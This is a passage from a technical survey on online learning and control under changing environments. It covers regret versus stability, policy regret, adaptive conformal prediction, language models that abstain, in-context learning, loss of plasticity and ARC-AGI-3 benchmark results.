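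| Average frequency of checks | Cost of checking if nothing changes | Expected loss before discovering the rise, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2,500 |
| Once in 2,500 rounds | 1 | 625 |
| Once in 100 rounds | 25 | 25 |

Zhang proves that, for problems like this, no learner can improve on the best such tradeoff by more than a constant factor. A learner with very low regret in an unchanging environment therefore cannot adapt quickly. The ordinary bandit algorithm in the previous section gave the worse treatment to only about 106 of 10,000 patients, but an algorithm that does this is safe only if the cure rates stay fixed.

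Zhang also compares a single learner that must handle every budget V with learners that know V in advance. Without noise, the single learner's regret must in some cases be higher by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4). For K = 2 options and T = 10,000 rounds, (T/K)^(1/4) is about 8. But the proven bound also includes a constant of 1/128, so it guarantees higher regret only when T/K exceeds about 270 million. The best strategy for low noise and an unknown budget is still an open problem.

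### When change never slows down

If the total drift V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so does the regret. An average drift of 0.001 per round gives V = 10 over 10,000 rounds and V = 10,000 over ten million, and the regret is of order 0.1 per round in both cases. Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 and found that regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when V was fixed and as T^1.00 when V grew as T^0.9. The theory predicts exponents of 0.67 and 0.97.

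The 2024 paper on MASTER points out that, under continuous drift, regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds T only if the drift slows over time. There is little reason to expect this in a market or a hospital. In such settings, the theorems are more useful for calculating the loss per round at a given rate of drift than for showing that the loss will vanish.

Any finite record satisfies some budget, so a budget is useful only if V is small over the period of interest or grows more slowly than T. Showing that a real environment satisfies such a budget is hard because V adds up changes in expected rewards, which nobody observes directly. Suppose a hospital calculates a cure rate from 100 patients each week, and the true rate stays at 50%. Sampling error alone would make successive weekly rates differ by an average of 5.6 percentage points, so two years of records would suggest a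 V of nearly 6 when the true value is zero. Monthly averages are less noisy but hide changes that reverse within a month. The records also contain no information about treatments that nobody received.

Better evidence could come from a large website that randomly assigns some of its visitors among all the options for several years. With enough visitors per hour, researchers could estimate V accurately for a month, a year and the whole period, and check whether it grows more slowly than time. To study prediction, they could train models on windows of different lengths and measure the error on the following day's data. Under steady drift, the error should fall and then rise as the window grows, and the length with the lowest error would give a rough estimate of Δ.

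Past data can't guarantee that the environment will stay within the same budget. Yang and colleagues give the example of Walmart in 2022, when a surge in inflation abruptly shifted customers' spending away from discretionary goods. A limit is better justified for some machines, because physics restricts how fast a part can heat up or a fuel tank can empty.

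## Whether low regret means stable behaviour

Online learners aim for low regret, while control engineers aim first for bounded signals. In general, neither guarantee implies the other.

Suppose a system's loss is its squared state, which equals k at time 2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is zero at all other times. After 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, the total loss is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. A comparator that keeps the state at zero has no loss, so the regret is also 210, well below the usual online learning target of √T, which is about 1,000 here. Yet the peaks grow without limit, and they are so rare that a short test could miss them. This signal doesn't model a real machine, but it proves that such a bound on total loss cannot rule out ever larger peaks.

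Stability does not guarantee low regret either. If one controller holds the state at 1 forever and another would have held it at 0, the first is stable but its regret grows by 1 at every step.

### Linear systems where the two go together

For some linear systems, a regret bound does imply stability. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, consider the system

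xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + wₜ, with feedback uₜ = −Kₜxₜ,

where an adversary chooses the disturbances wₜ up to a fixed size. The comparator is the best sequence of inputs that anyone could choose with full knowledge of the disturbances and costs. Regret is "linear" if it is at most C₀ + CT for every T, with the same constants for all permitted starting states, disturbances and costs. Online learners count regret proportional to T as failure, but here it is a useful limit because an unstable loop exceeds it.

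If A, B and K never change, the regret is linear if and only if the loop is stable. The theorem requires that some linear feedback stabilises the plant, and that the cost of each step is at least a constant times ‖x‖² and at most another constant times (‖x‖² + ‖u‖²).

Suppose a one-dimensional loop follows xₜ₊₁ = fxₜ + 1 from a state of zero, and the cost at each step is the square of the state. If f = 0.5, the state approaches 2 and the total cost over 100 steps stays below 400. If f = 1, the state at time t is t, so the total cost over 100 steps is 338,350, and over T steps it grows roughly as T³/3. Because a stabilising feedback exists, the comparator's cost grows at most in proportion to T, so the second loop's regret grows faster than linearly.

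The lower limit on the cost matters because the total of some costs can stay bounded even when the system is unstable. Reinforcement learning, for example, often discounts later costs. Suppose the state starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, while the cost at time t is 0.8ᵗ times the squared state. The discounted cost then shrinks by about 3% a step, and its total never exceeds 32, even though the state is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. Karapetyan and colleagues show that even the optimal controller for a discounted cost can leave the plant unstable.

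When the matrices change over time, linear regret still implies that the state tends to zero once the disturbances stop, provided the loop matrices Fₜ = Aₜ − BₜKₜ meet two more conditions. Each must be invertible, and the size of their product up to time T must either tend to a limit, possibly infinite, or keep varying between two positive finite values.

The converse needs more than this kind of stability. Consider xₜ₊₁ = (t/(t + 1))xₜ + wₜ. Without disturbances, the state shrinks as 1/t. With a constant disturbance of 1, it grows to about t/2, and the sum of its squares up to time T grows as T³/12. Karapetyan and colleagues therefore require that bounded disturbances always keep the state bounded, and that the effects of the starting state on all later states have a finite sum. Under these conditions, and with the same limits on cost, the regret is linear.

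Both directions are proved only for gains Kₜ that do not depend on earlier states or inputs, so neither covers a controller that learns from the plant. Such a controller sets its gains using those states and inputs, which makes the closed loop nonlinear.

### Policy regret

Ordinary regret is also the wrong measure for most control problems because, as with the traffic forecasts earlier, it does not account for how other actions would have changed later rounds. Suppose a robot falls down the stairs in its first round and every command fails from then on. All commands are equally useless, so the robot's ordinary regret is zero.

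Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure. Let the loss ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) depend on all actions so far. The two measures are

ordinary regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min_a Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a),

policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min_a Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

Policy regret compares the learner's performance with how it would have performed if it had taken a fixed action from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary responds to the learner. A learner could even achieve low ordinary regret by repeating an action that makes every later option equally bad.

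No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. When there are two actions, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least ½. In some environments, starting with that action leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does later, while starting with the other leads to no losses. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected policy regret is then about 5,000 or more, although the ordinary regret is zero.

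A guarantee is possible if the loss depends only on the current action and the last m. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with ordinary regret R(T), hold each of its actions for τ rounds, and give it only the average loss of each block. If τ exceeds m, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Suppose R(T) is √T, m is 1 and T is a million. With blocks of 100 rounds, the bound is 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The ordinary regret would be 1,000, so the environment's memory makes the problem much harder, but the bound per round is still small.

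### Online nonstochastic control

The effect of old inputs on a stable plant fades over time, which makes low policy regret possible in control. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, consider a plant xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ with known A and B. An adversary chooses disturbances of bounded size and a convex cost for each step. The comparator is the best fixed linear feedback uₜ = −Kxₜ among those that stabilise the plant with a set margin. It is scored on the states it would itself have produced, so this is policy regret.

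Gradient descent on K, the obvious method, fails because the cost is not convex in K. Suppose xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ starts at zero and the disturbances are 1, 0 and −1. If uₜ = −kxₜ, the next three states are 1, z and z² − 1, where z = 2 − k. The sum of their squares is 1.81 for k = 1.5 and for k = 2.5, but 2 for k = 2. The average of two gains can therefore be worse than either, which never happens with a convex cost.

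Agarwal and colleagues instead let the controller respond to past disturbances:

uₜ = −Kxₜ + M₁wₜ₋₁ + … + M_H wₜ₋H.

The designer fixes a stabilising K in advance, and the learner adjusts only the matrices M. The learner can calculate each past disturbance as wₜ₋₁ = xₜ − Axₜ₋₁ − Buₜ₋₁. In the example, with K = 2 and two past disturbances, the states become 1, m₁ and m₂ − 1. Their total squared size, 1 + m₁² + (m₂ − 1)², is convex in m₁ and m₂. Linear feedback allows only m₁ = z and m₂ = z², which form a curve in the (m₁, m₂) plane. Allowing the whole plane makes the problem convex and lowers the minimum total from 1.75 to 1.

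The cost at time t still depends on all earlier choices of M, but their influence fades. If the loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, a disturbance has lost 99.99% of its direct effect after 88 steps. The learner can therefore ignore everything older than a window whose length grows only as log T. It applies gradient descent to the cost it would have incurred by using the current M throughout the window. Each gradient step is small, so the recent choices of M are nearly equal and this calculated cost is close to the real one.

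The regret is of order √T log T, close to the √T bound for gradient descent without a plant. *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems* (Lin, Preiss and colleagues, 2022) later removed the log T factor. The state also stays bounded, but this follows from the designer's choice of K and a limit on the size of M, not from the low regret.

### Learning a plant with added noise

If A and B are unknown, the controller has to experiment. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, determine the lowest possible regret for the linear quadratic regulator, where the costs are quadratic and the disturbances random. With d_x state variables and d_u inputs, it is of order

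√(d_u² d_x T),

up to logarithms. For six state variables, two inputs and 10,000 steps this is about 490, ignoring constants, and doubling the number of inputs doubles it.

A simple controller achieves this rate by treating its estimates of A and B as exact (certainty equivalence) and adding random noise to the input. Gibson and Acharya describe a common choice, noise whose variance shrinks as 1/√t.

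A rough calculation shows why such crude exploration is good enough. Noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the cost of each step, and after t steps the squared error of the estimates is about 1/(tσ²). The cost is a smooth function of the gain and flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain raises the cost only by about the square of the error. The combined loss per step, σ² + 1/(tσ²), is smallest when σ² = 1/√t, and it adds up to about 4√T over T steps. If the cost rose in proportion to the error itself, the total would grow as T^(2/3). Simchowitz and Foster leave open whether this problem is "a fluke" or others are as easy.

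Karapetyan and colleagues note that the method produces a stabilising feedback if its estimates are accurate enough. Until then, something else has to keep an unstable plant under control. *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020) proves regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for unknown plants with adversarial disturbances, but its method also needs a stabilising controller to start from.

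After 10,000 steps, the variance of the noise is 1% of its initial value. Gibson and Acharya observe that optimal regret requires the rate of learning to fall over time, either directly or through less exploration. As with bandit algorithms, slower learning is risky if the environment may change later.

### Plants that keep changing

Lin and colleagues combine policy regret with the earlier idea of regret on every interval. For each interval, they compare the learner's cost with the cost the best fixed parameter would have incurred if the controller had used it from the start of the run. When the cost is convex in the parameters, their gradient method keeps this regret to order √T on all intervals at once, even if the plant and the costs change.

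The method needs only the derivatives of the dynamics and costs along the path the plant actually takes, not a complete model. Lin and colleagues' theorem requires two forms of stability, both for parameters that change slowly. Two copies of the plant that start in different states but use the same parameters must approach each other exponentially fast, and a plant that starts at zero must stay within a fixed distance of it. They prove that, under some further conditions, if both properties hold for every fixed parameter, they also hold when the parameters change slowly enough. When the cost is not convex, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the sum of the squared gradients to order √((1 + V)T), where V measures how much the plant, costs and policies change. The controller then stays close to points where small adjustments would not help, but a very different setting might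 be much better.

If the controller knows nothing about how the plant is changing, even stability may be impossible. Suppose xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + bₜuₜ, where a coin toss at each step sets bₜ to 1 or −1 after the controller has chosen its input uₜ. The expected value of xₜ₊₁² is 4xₜ² + uₜ², so the expected squared state at least quadruples at every step, whatever the controller does. A controller that knew bₜ in advance could bring the state to zero in one step. If b changes only rarely, a controller can infer the new sign from the plant's response and correct its input. A guarantee for unknown dynamics therefore has to assume a limit on how often or how far they change.

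### Switching between candidate controllers

Engineers often have several finished controllers and don't know which of them will work. Using a bandit algorithm to choose among them, with one option per controller, can destabilise the plant. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Exp3, with or without holding each choice for a block of steps. An unstable controller may seem to perform well during a block that starts from a small state. Once it has made the state large, a good controller will seem to perform badly because it starts from that large state.

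Their algorithm adds a test. Let x₀ be the state when a controller takes over. After s steps, the state must satisfy

‖x‖ ≤ κρˢ‖x₀‖ + βw,

where w is the largest possible disturbance and κ, ρ and β describe how a good controller would behave. If the state exceeds this limit, the algorithm removes the controller permanently. With κ = 2, ρ = 0.9 and βw = 1, a controller that takes over at a state of 10 and leaves it at 5 fails after 16 steps.

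Only one of the candidates has to be good, and the algorithm doesn't need a model of the plant, which may be nonlinear. With N candidates, of which M fail the stability condition, the policy regret is of order

N^(1/3)T^(2/3) + e^(cM)

for some constant c, up to logarithms. The exponential term reflects the danger of trying several unstable controllers in a row. If each can triple the state before the test removes it, five in a row multiply it by 243 and ten by about 59,000. This term does not grow with T, and in the long run the bound on the average size of the state is the same as for a good controller used from the start. For a real machine, however, a single excursion of that size could be fatal.

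Li and colleagues tested the new algorithm on a simulated drone with 81 candidate controllers. Exp3 with blocks produced large spikes in the drone's path. Another method, which sticks with the first stabilising controller it finds, kept the drone closer to the target than the new algorithm did at first, but further away later. Its regret grew in proportion to time because it never searched for a better controller.

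The theorem assumes that the plant itself stays the same, and Li and colleagues leave changing plants to future work. If the plant could change, permanently removing a controller that fails today would be a mistake, since that controller might be the only one that works after a change.

### Disputes over the comparator

A regret bound guarantees little if the comparator performs poorly. In *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, Hebbar and Langbort (2025) object to comparing learners with the best linear feedback. This comparator comes from the linear quadratic regulator, where a linear feedback is optimal, but it can perform poorly with other costs. Suppose the cost is (x − 5)² and there are no disturbances. A suitable constant input would hold the state at 5, where the cost is zero. Every stabilising linear feedback takes the state to 0, where the cost is 25 per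 step, so a learner could have no regret against the best of them and still incur that cost at every step.

Hebbar and Langbort propose the best constant input as the comparator. Their learner uses gradient descent to choose a target state and applies the input that would hold an undisturbed plant there. Its regret is of order √T. In 20 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the best constant input consistently had a lower total cost than the best controller of the kind Agarwal and colleagues use.

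But a constant input cannot respond to disturbances. One example is the plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where w is 1 for 1,000 steps and −1 for the next 1,000, and the cost is the squared state. The best constant input is zero, which leaves the squared state near 100 most of the time. The feedback uₜ = −0.9xₜ keeps it at 1. Adding a constant input to the controllers of Agarwal and colleagues would meet both objections, and the cost would remain convex because the state also depends linearly on that constant.

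Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, allow the comparator any steady state that a feedback u = −Kx + v can hold, with a limit on v. Their learner changes K as it runs, and switching controllers can cause instability. It therefore keeps each controller long enough to at least halve the plant's distance from its steady state. If the distance can first grow fivefold but then shrinks by 10% a step, this takes 22 steps. The expected regret is again of order √T.

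The feedback −Kx + v enlarges the set of steady states only because the limit applies to v and not to the whole input. If the feedback holds the plant at z, so that z = Az + B(v − Kz), then the constant input v − Kz has the same steady state. For example, with xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ and inputs between −1 and 1, no constant input can hold a state above 2. The feedback u = 0.4x + v with v = 1 holds the state at 10, but the total input there is 5, which a motor limited to 1 could not supply.

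Dynamic regret uses a comparator that moves with the costs, so there is no need to choose one fixed target. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds it by the sum of a constant, a multiple of the path length (which measures how much the costs vary) and a multiple of the total size of the disturbances. This resembles the stability bound of Bartos and colleagues for drifting parameters. The regret bound is weak when small disturbances persist. A disturbance of size 0.1 at every step adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 steps, so the regret may still grow in proportion to time.

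### Choosing between the promises

A regret bound suits a system that can do only limited damage in any one round, such as a traffic forecaster or an ad selector. An aircraft or a power grid first needs a limit on how far it can deviate at any moment. Regret is then a reasonable way to compare the fuel or energy use of controllers that meet this limit.

A theorem could guarantee both low regret and stability by limiting the regret on every interval by an amount that depends on the length of the interval, not of the whole run. The √T bound of Lin and colleagues allows an excess cost of order 100 in a single step of a 10,000-step run. A bound for one-step intervals that didn't grow with the length of the run would limit every peak, provided that the cost grows with the state and the comparator's state stays bounded. It would also rule out the signal with growing peaks.

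If the plant is unknown and changes, the learner must also find a stabilising controller before the state grows too large, and must do so again after each change. Suppose each search tries five unstable controllers in a row and each triples the state, so that it grows 243-fold. If a good controller then shrinks the state by 10% a step, recovery takes 53 steps, and the plant would have to stay nearly the same for at least that long after each search.

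## How far the guarantees reach for neural networks and language models

Most of the theorems so far assume convex losses, linear systems or small classes of models, and neural networks rarely fit any of these. Even two hidden units are enough to make the loss non-convex in the weights. Suppose a network outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) and the right answer is always |x|. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both produce exactly |x|. If the loss were convex, their average, (0, 0), would be perfect too, but it produces 0 for every input.

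Some guarantees hold for any model, however large, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the true answers that arrive later. Others depend on the network's structure and training, and researchers have proved these only for fairly simple networks. The running time of the TDS learners for neural networks, for example, grows steeply with each extra layer.

### Prediction sets that widen after a miss

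A model can give a prediction set instead of a single answer, such as a range of temperatures that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model's past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 3 degrees of the truth, the set is the new forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks that condition.

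Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the sets as the data arrive. Their rule keeps a level αₜ, and the set in round t contains every value whose error would be no larger than the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors. A lower level therefore gives a wider set. After each round,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001.

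The proof needs only two observations. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible value, so the next round is a hit and the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Since the left side can't leave its range, the number of misses can't move far from αT:

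|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the miss rate is between 9.09% and 10.91%. The equation limits excess misses even more tightly. The level starts only 0.1 above zero, so there can be at most 11 more misses than the intended 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses all the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock market volatility. They show results for four stocks, chosen because sets with a fixed level clearly failed on them. For example, the fixed sets failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, the miss rate over two-year windows stayed within the range around 10% that chance alone would produce.

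### What the average can hide

Because the proof uses no property of the model, a useless model can also meet the bound. For example, a forecaster that predicts the set of all possible values in nine rounds out of ten, and an empty set in the tenth, has a miss rate of exactly 10%.

The misses can also come in one long run. Suppose a model's errors shrink steadily for 900 rounds. Every set then contains the true value, and the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. If the errors then jump above all earlier ones and keep growing, the next 100 sets can all miss, which brings the level back to 0.1. The miss rate over the 1,000 rounds is exactly 10%, and the pattern can repeat. A step of 0.1 would limit such runs to about 12 misses, but a single miss would then lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, so the sets would swing between narrow and very wide.

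The original paper also proves a bound on errors over short periods, but only if the designer knows the size of the shift, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and nobody refits the forecasting model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops all three conditions, though its bound still depends on how smoothly the errors are distributed.

Strict control of the long-run average also has a drawback when nothing shifts. An ideal forecaster has exactly a 10% chance of a miss in every round. Over a million independent rounds, its number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference always keeps the number within 91 of 100,000, so it must sometimes change sets that were already right. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that if the permitted deviation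 in the miss rate shrinks as T^(−β), the number of rounds in which a method's hits and misses differ from the ideal forecaster's is at least of order √T or T^β, whichever is larger. For β up to ½, the long-run guarantee therefore does not increase the order of this number, since learning the distribution already leads to differences in order √T rounds.

Gui and colleagues reach this limit by using ordinary conformal sets and overriding them only when the count of misses is about to leave its permitted range. A simpler fix is to shrink the steps of adaptive conformal inference over time, but at β = ½ this produces on the order of T^(3/4) disagreements. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 disagreements over 10,000 rounds instead of 100.

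### Choosing among networks trained on different pasts

An outdated network's prediction sets may keep the right miss rate only by growing very wide, so the network has to adapt as well. Mazzetto and Upfal's method for choosing how much old data to use would require several full training runs of a neural network in every round.

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares only a small pool of trained networks. Data arrive in batches, and the learner sees each batch's labels after predicting them. Like the scheme of Daniely and colleagues, the paper's method, AWE, runs copies of any training procedure with different starting times and lifetimes. Each copy trains only on data that arrive after it starts, and at most about 20 copies are active at once in a run of 1,024 rounds.

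Baby and colleagues prove that at least one active copy has trained only on data from after the last change in distribution, and has seen at least a quarter of that data. The scheme of Daniely and colleagues lacks this property. For example, if the distribution changes after the first of ten rounds, every copy active at the start of the ninth round dates from round 8 or later, so none has seen more than one of the seven batches since the change.

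AWE sets aside part of each batch to test the copies, and it estimates each copy's present accuracy with Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling windows. It then predicts with the copy, or the weighted combination of copies, that has the highest estimate. Let m be the number of test examples per round and r the number of rounds since the last change. For two classes, a second theorem shows that, with high probability, the shortfall from the most accurate network of the same architecture is at most

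(shortfall of the best option in the pool) + order of 1/√(mr),

up to logarithms. With m = 100 and r = 25, the last term is about 0.02. The theorem puts no limit on the first term, which depends on how well the network trains on the data it gets.

Baby and colleagues tested AWE on networks that classified satellite images, news headlines and research papers from successive years. They combined it with five training methods on each of the three data sets, and average accuracy rose in all 15 cases, by 0.13 to 3.24 percentage points. The scheme of Daniely and colleagues lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to 6.16 points, although it also has a proven guarantee. AWE's accuracy sometimes dropped just after an abrupt change, when test results from the previous batch were misleading.

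### Language models that decline to answer

Companies use language models to choose from fixed lists of options, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides when such a model should abstain. It gives each decision a risk score, based mainly on how uncertain the model's probabilities are, and the model answers only if the score is below a threshold.

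The system certifies the threshold on labelled cases that were not used to build the score. It tries candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive. For each one, it counts the errors among the answered cases and calculates the highest error rate that is plausible at 90% confidence. It stops at the first threshold where this rate is at or above the target, and uses the last one that passed. With 100 answered cases, at most five errors are acceptable for a target of 10%, and at most one for a target of 5%.

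For any language model, if the labelled cases and the later ones are exchangeable, then with probability at least 90% the error rate among answered cases is within the target. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no such guarantee is possible for a shift the system has never seen, so they measured how often the system failed. They ran 27 tests on each of two sizes of the model Qwen3, using nine shifted test sets and three training runs. The table compares their system with one that uses the model's highest probability as its score, for a target error rate of 10%.

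| Model and score | Cases answered | Average error among answers | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Small model, SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Larger model, highest probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger model, SHIFT-JEV | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The learned score helped the small model a lot but barely helped the larger one. At a target of 5%, the system answered none of the small model's shifted cases and only 1.4% of the larger model's, so its lack of failures there means little. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, every possible answer was wrong, but both models still answered about 60% of the time.

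New labels can renew the certificate after a shift, but 160 were often too few. On financial news, the small model's renewed threshold let it answer 1.2% of cases, and 40% of those answers were wrong.

### What a transformer can learn from its prompt

Language models also adapt without any change to their weights, by using examples in the prompt. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose attention layers combine earlier parts of the prompt according to their similarity to the current part. Suppose the prompt contains n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a linear rule, followed by a new input x. A simplified attention layer can output

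ŷ = (w/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

A linear model that starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent makes exactly this prediction. With the loss Σᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)²/(2n), the gradient at zero is −(1/n)Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so a step of size w gives θ = (w/n)Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. In 2023 Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett proved that training does find them for a single layer of this simplified kind, trained on prompts with randomly drawn linear rules. They also proved that the trained layer handles new linear rules but fails when the distribution of the inputs in the prompt changes.

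To see why, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the rule is y = θx, and the training inputs have an average square of 1. For long prompts, training leads to w ≈ 1, so the layer multiplies θx by the average of xᵢ² and predicts about θx. If the inputs in a later prompt have an average square of 4, the layer predicts 4θx. Ordinary least squares would divide by the average square and be right in both cases. The layer therefore adapts to concept shift between prompts, but this covariate shift makes its predictions four times too large.

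There seems to be no comparable theorem for full-size language models, which have many layers, a more complicated form of attention, and text as input. If a model also acts, its prompt includes its own outputs alongside the examples, which can lead to self-delusion.

### Networks that stop learning

Guarantees for learners that keep updating assume that they can still learn. Neural networks can gradually lose this ability during long training on changing data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, where a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model.

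Simple cases of this are easy to prove. If a hidden unit computes max(0, w·x) and w·x is negative for every input, the gradient for its weights is zero, so gradient descent never changes them. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and could be replaced by a single unit. In 2025 Amir Joudaki and colleagues analysed such frozen and duplicated units as traps that gradient descent cannot leave.

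Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep resetting a few little-used units to random values. This worked in their experiments, but experiments don't prove that a network will stay able to learn. The 2026 tests of SHIFT-JEV don't settle whether it will, because each model was retrained on at most four successive data sets. AWE regularly starts new copies, which should limit the loss of learning ability, but its theorem would still hold if every copy had stopped learning.

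### Adaptation measured without a proof

Language models have recently become much better at adapting to unfamiliar environments, though no theorem explains or guarantees it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that needs 100 actions for a level that takes a person 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, and a revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%.

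The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. A second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, raised the score to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an older model. Any guarantee would therefore have to cover how the harness handles memory as well as the model itself.

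Part of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles. Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have known the benchmark's format, and The Decoder reports much smaller gains on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored below its predecessor on one of those games, which combined rules in a less familiar way.

A benchmark score can still support a statistical guarantee if the games are a random sample. With 50 independent games, each scored from 0 to 1, the model's true average is at most 17 percentage points below its measured average, with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers new games from the same source, but not the model's performance in a hospital or a market.

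### Assumptions that a deployed system can test

The long-run bound for prediction sets holds without assumptions about the data, but the system must receive the true answer after each prediction. Users can use these answers to check for clusters of misses. If each set independently had a 10% chance of missing the true answer, 20 or more misses in 100 rounds would occur in only about two of every thousand such periods.

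Data can show that exchangeability has been violated but can't prove that it holds. In simulated streams of cases, Saeed and colleagues' best detectors of unusual inputs or risky decisions caught 97% to 100% of complete switches to new subjects or new kinds of request, on average within 13 cases. They missed almost every shift in which only the frequencies of the correct options changed. A test that counts the model's predicted labels caught 95% of those shifts for the small model and 99% for the larger one, but also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams. None of these tests replaces fresh labels for detecting concept shift.

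A designer can test for loss of plasticity by training the deployed network and a new one on the same recent data. If the new network is more accurate on later cases, the old one may have lost some of its ability to learn, or its earlier training may be interfering with learning from the recent data.

These checks become harder when people act on the predictions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it correctly predicts that 40% of a high-risk group would return without further care. If doctors give the whole group a follow-up appointment that halves the risk, only 20% return, and the accurate model looks badly wrong. Checking only patients without an appointment can also mislead, because doctors tend not to give appointments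 to lower-risk patients. Feng and colleagues therefore compare monitoring based on ordinary records with monitoring based on randomly assigned appointments. Ordinary records are enough only under further assumptions, such as that every kind of patient sometimes gets an appointment and sometimes doesn't. Random assignment removes the bias caused by doctors' choices, but it leaves some high-risk patients without an appointment.
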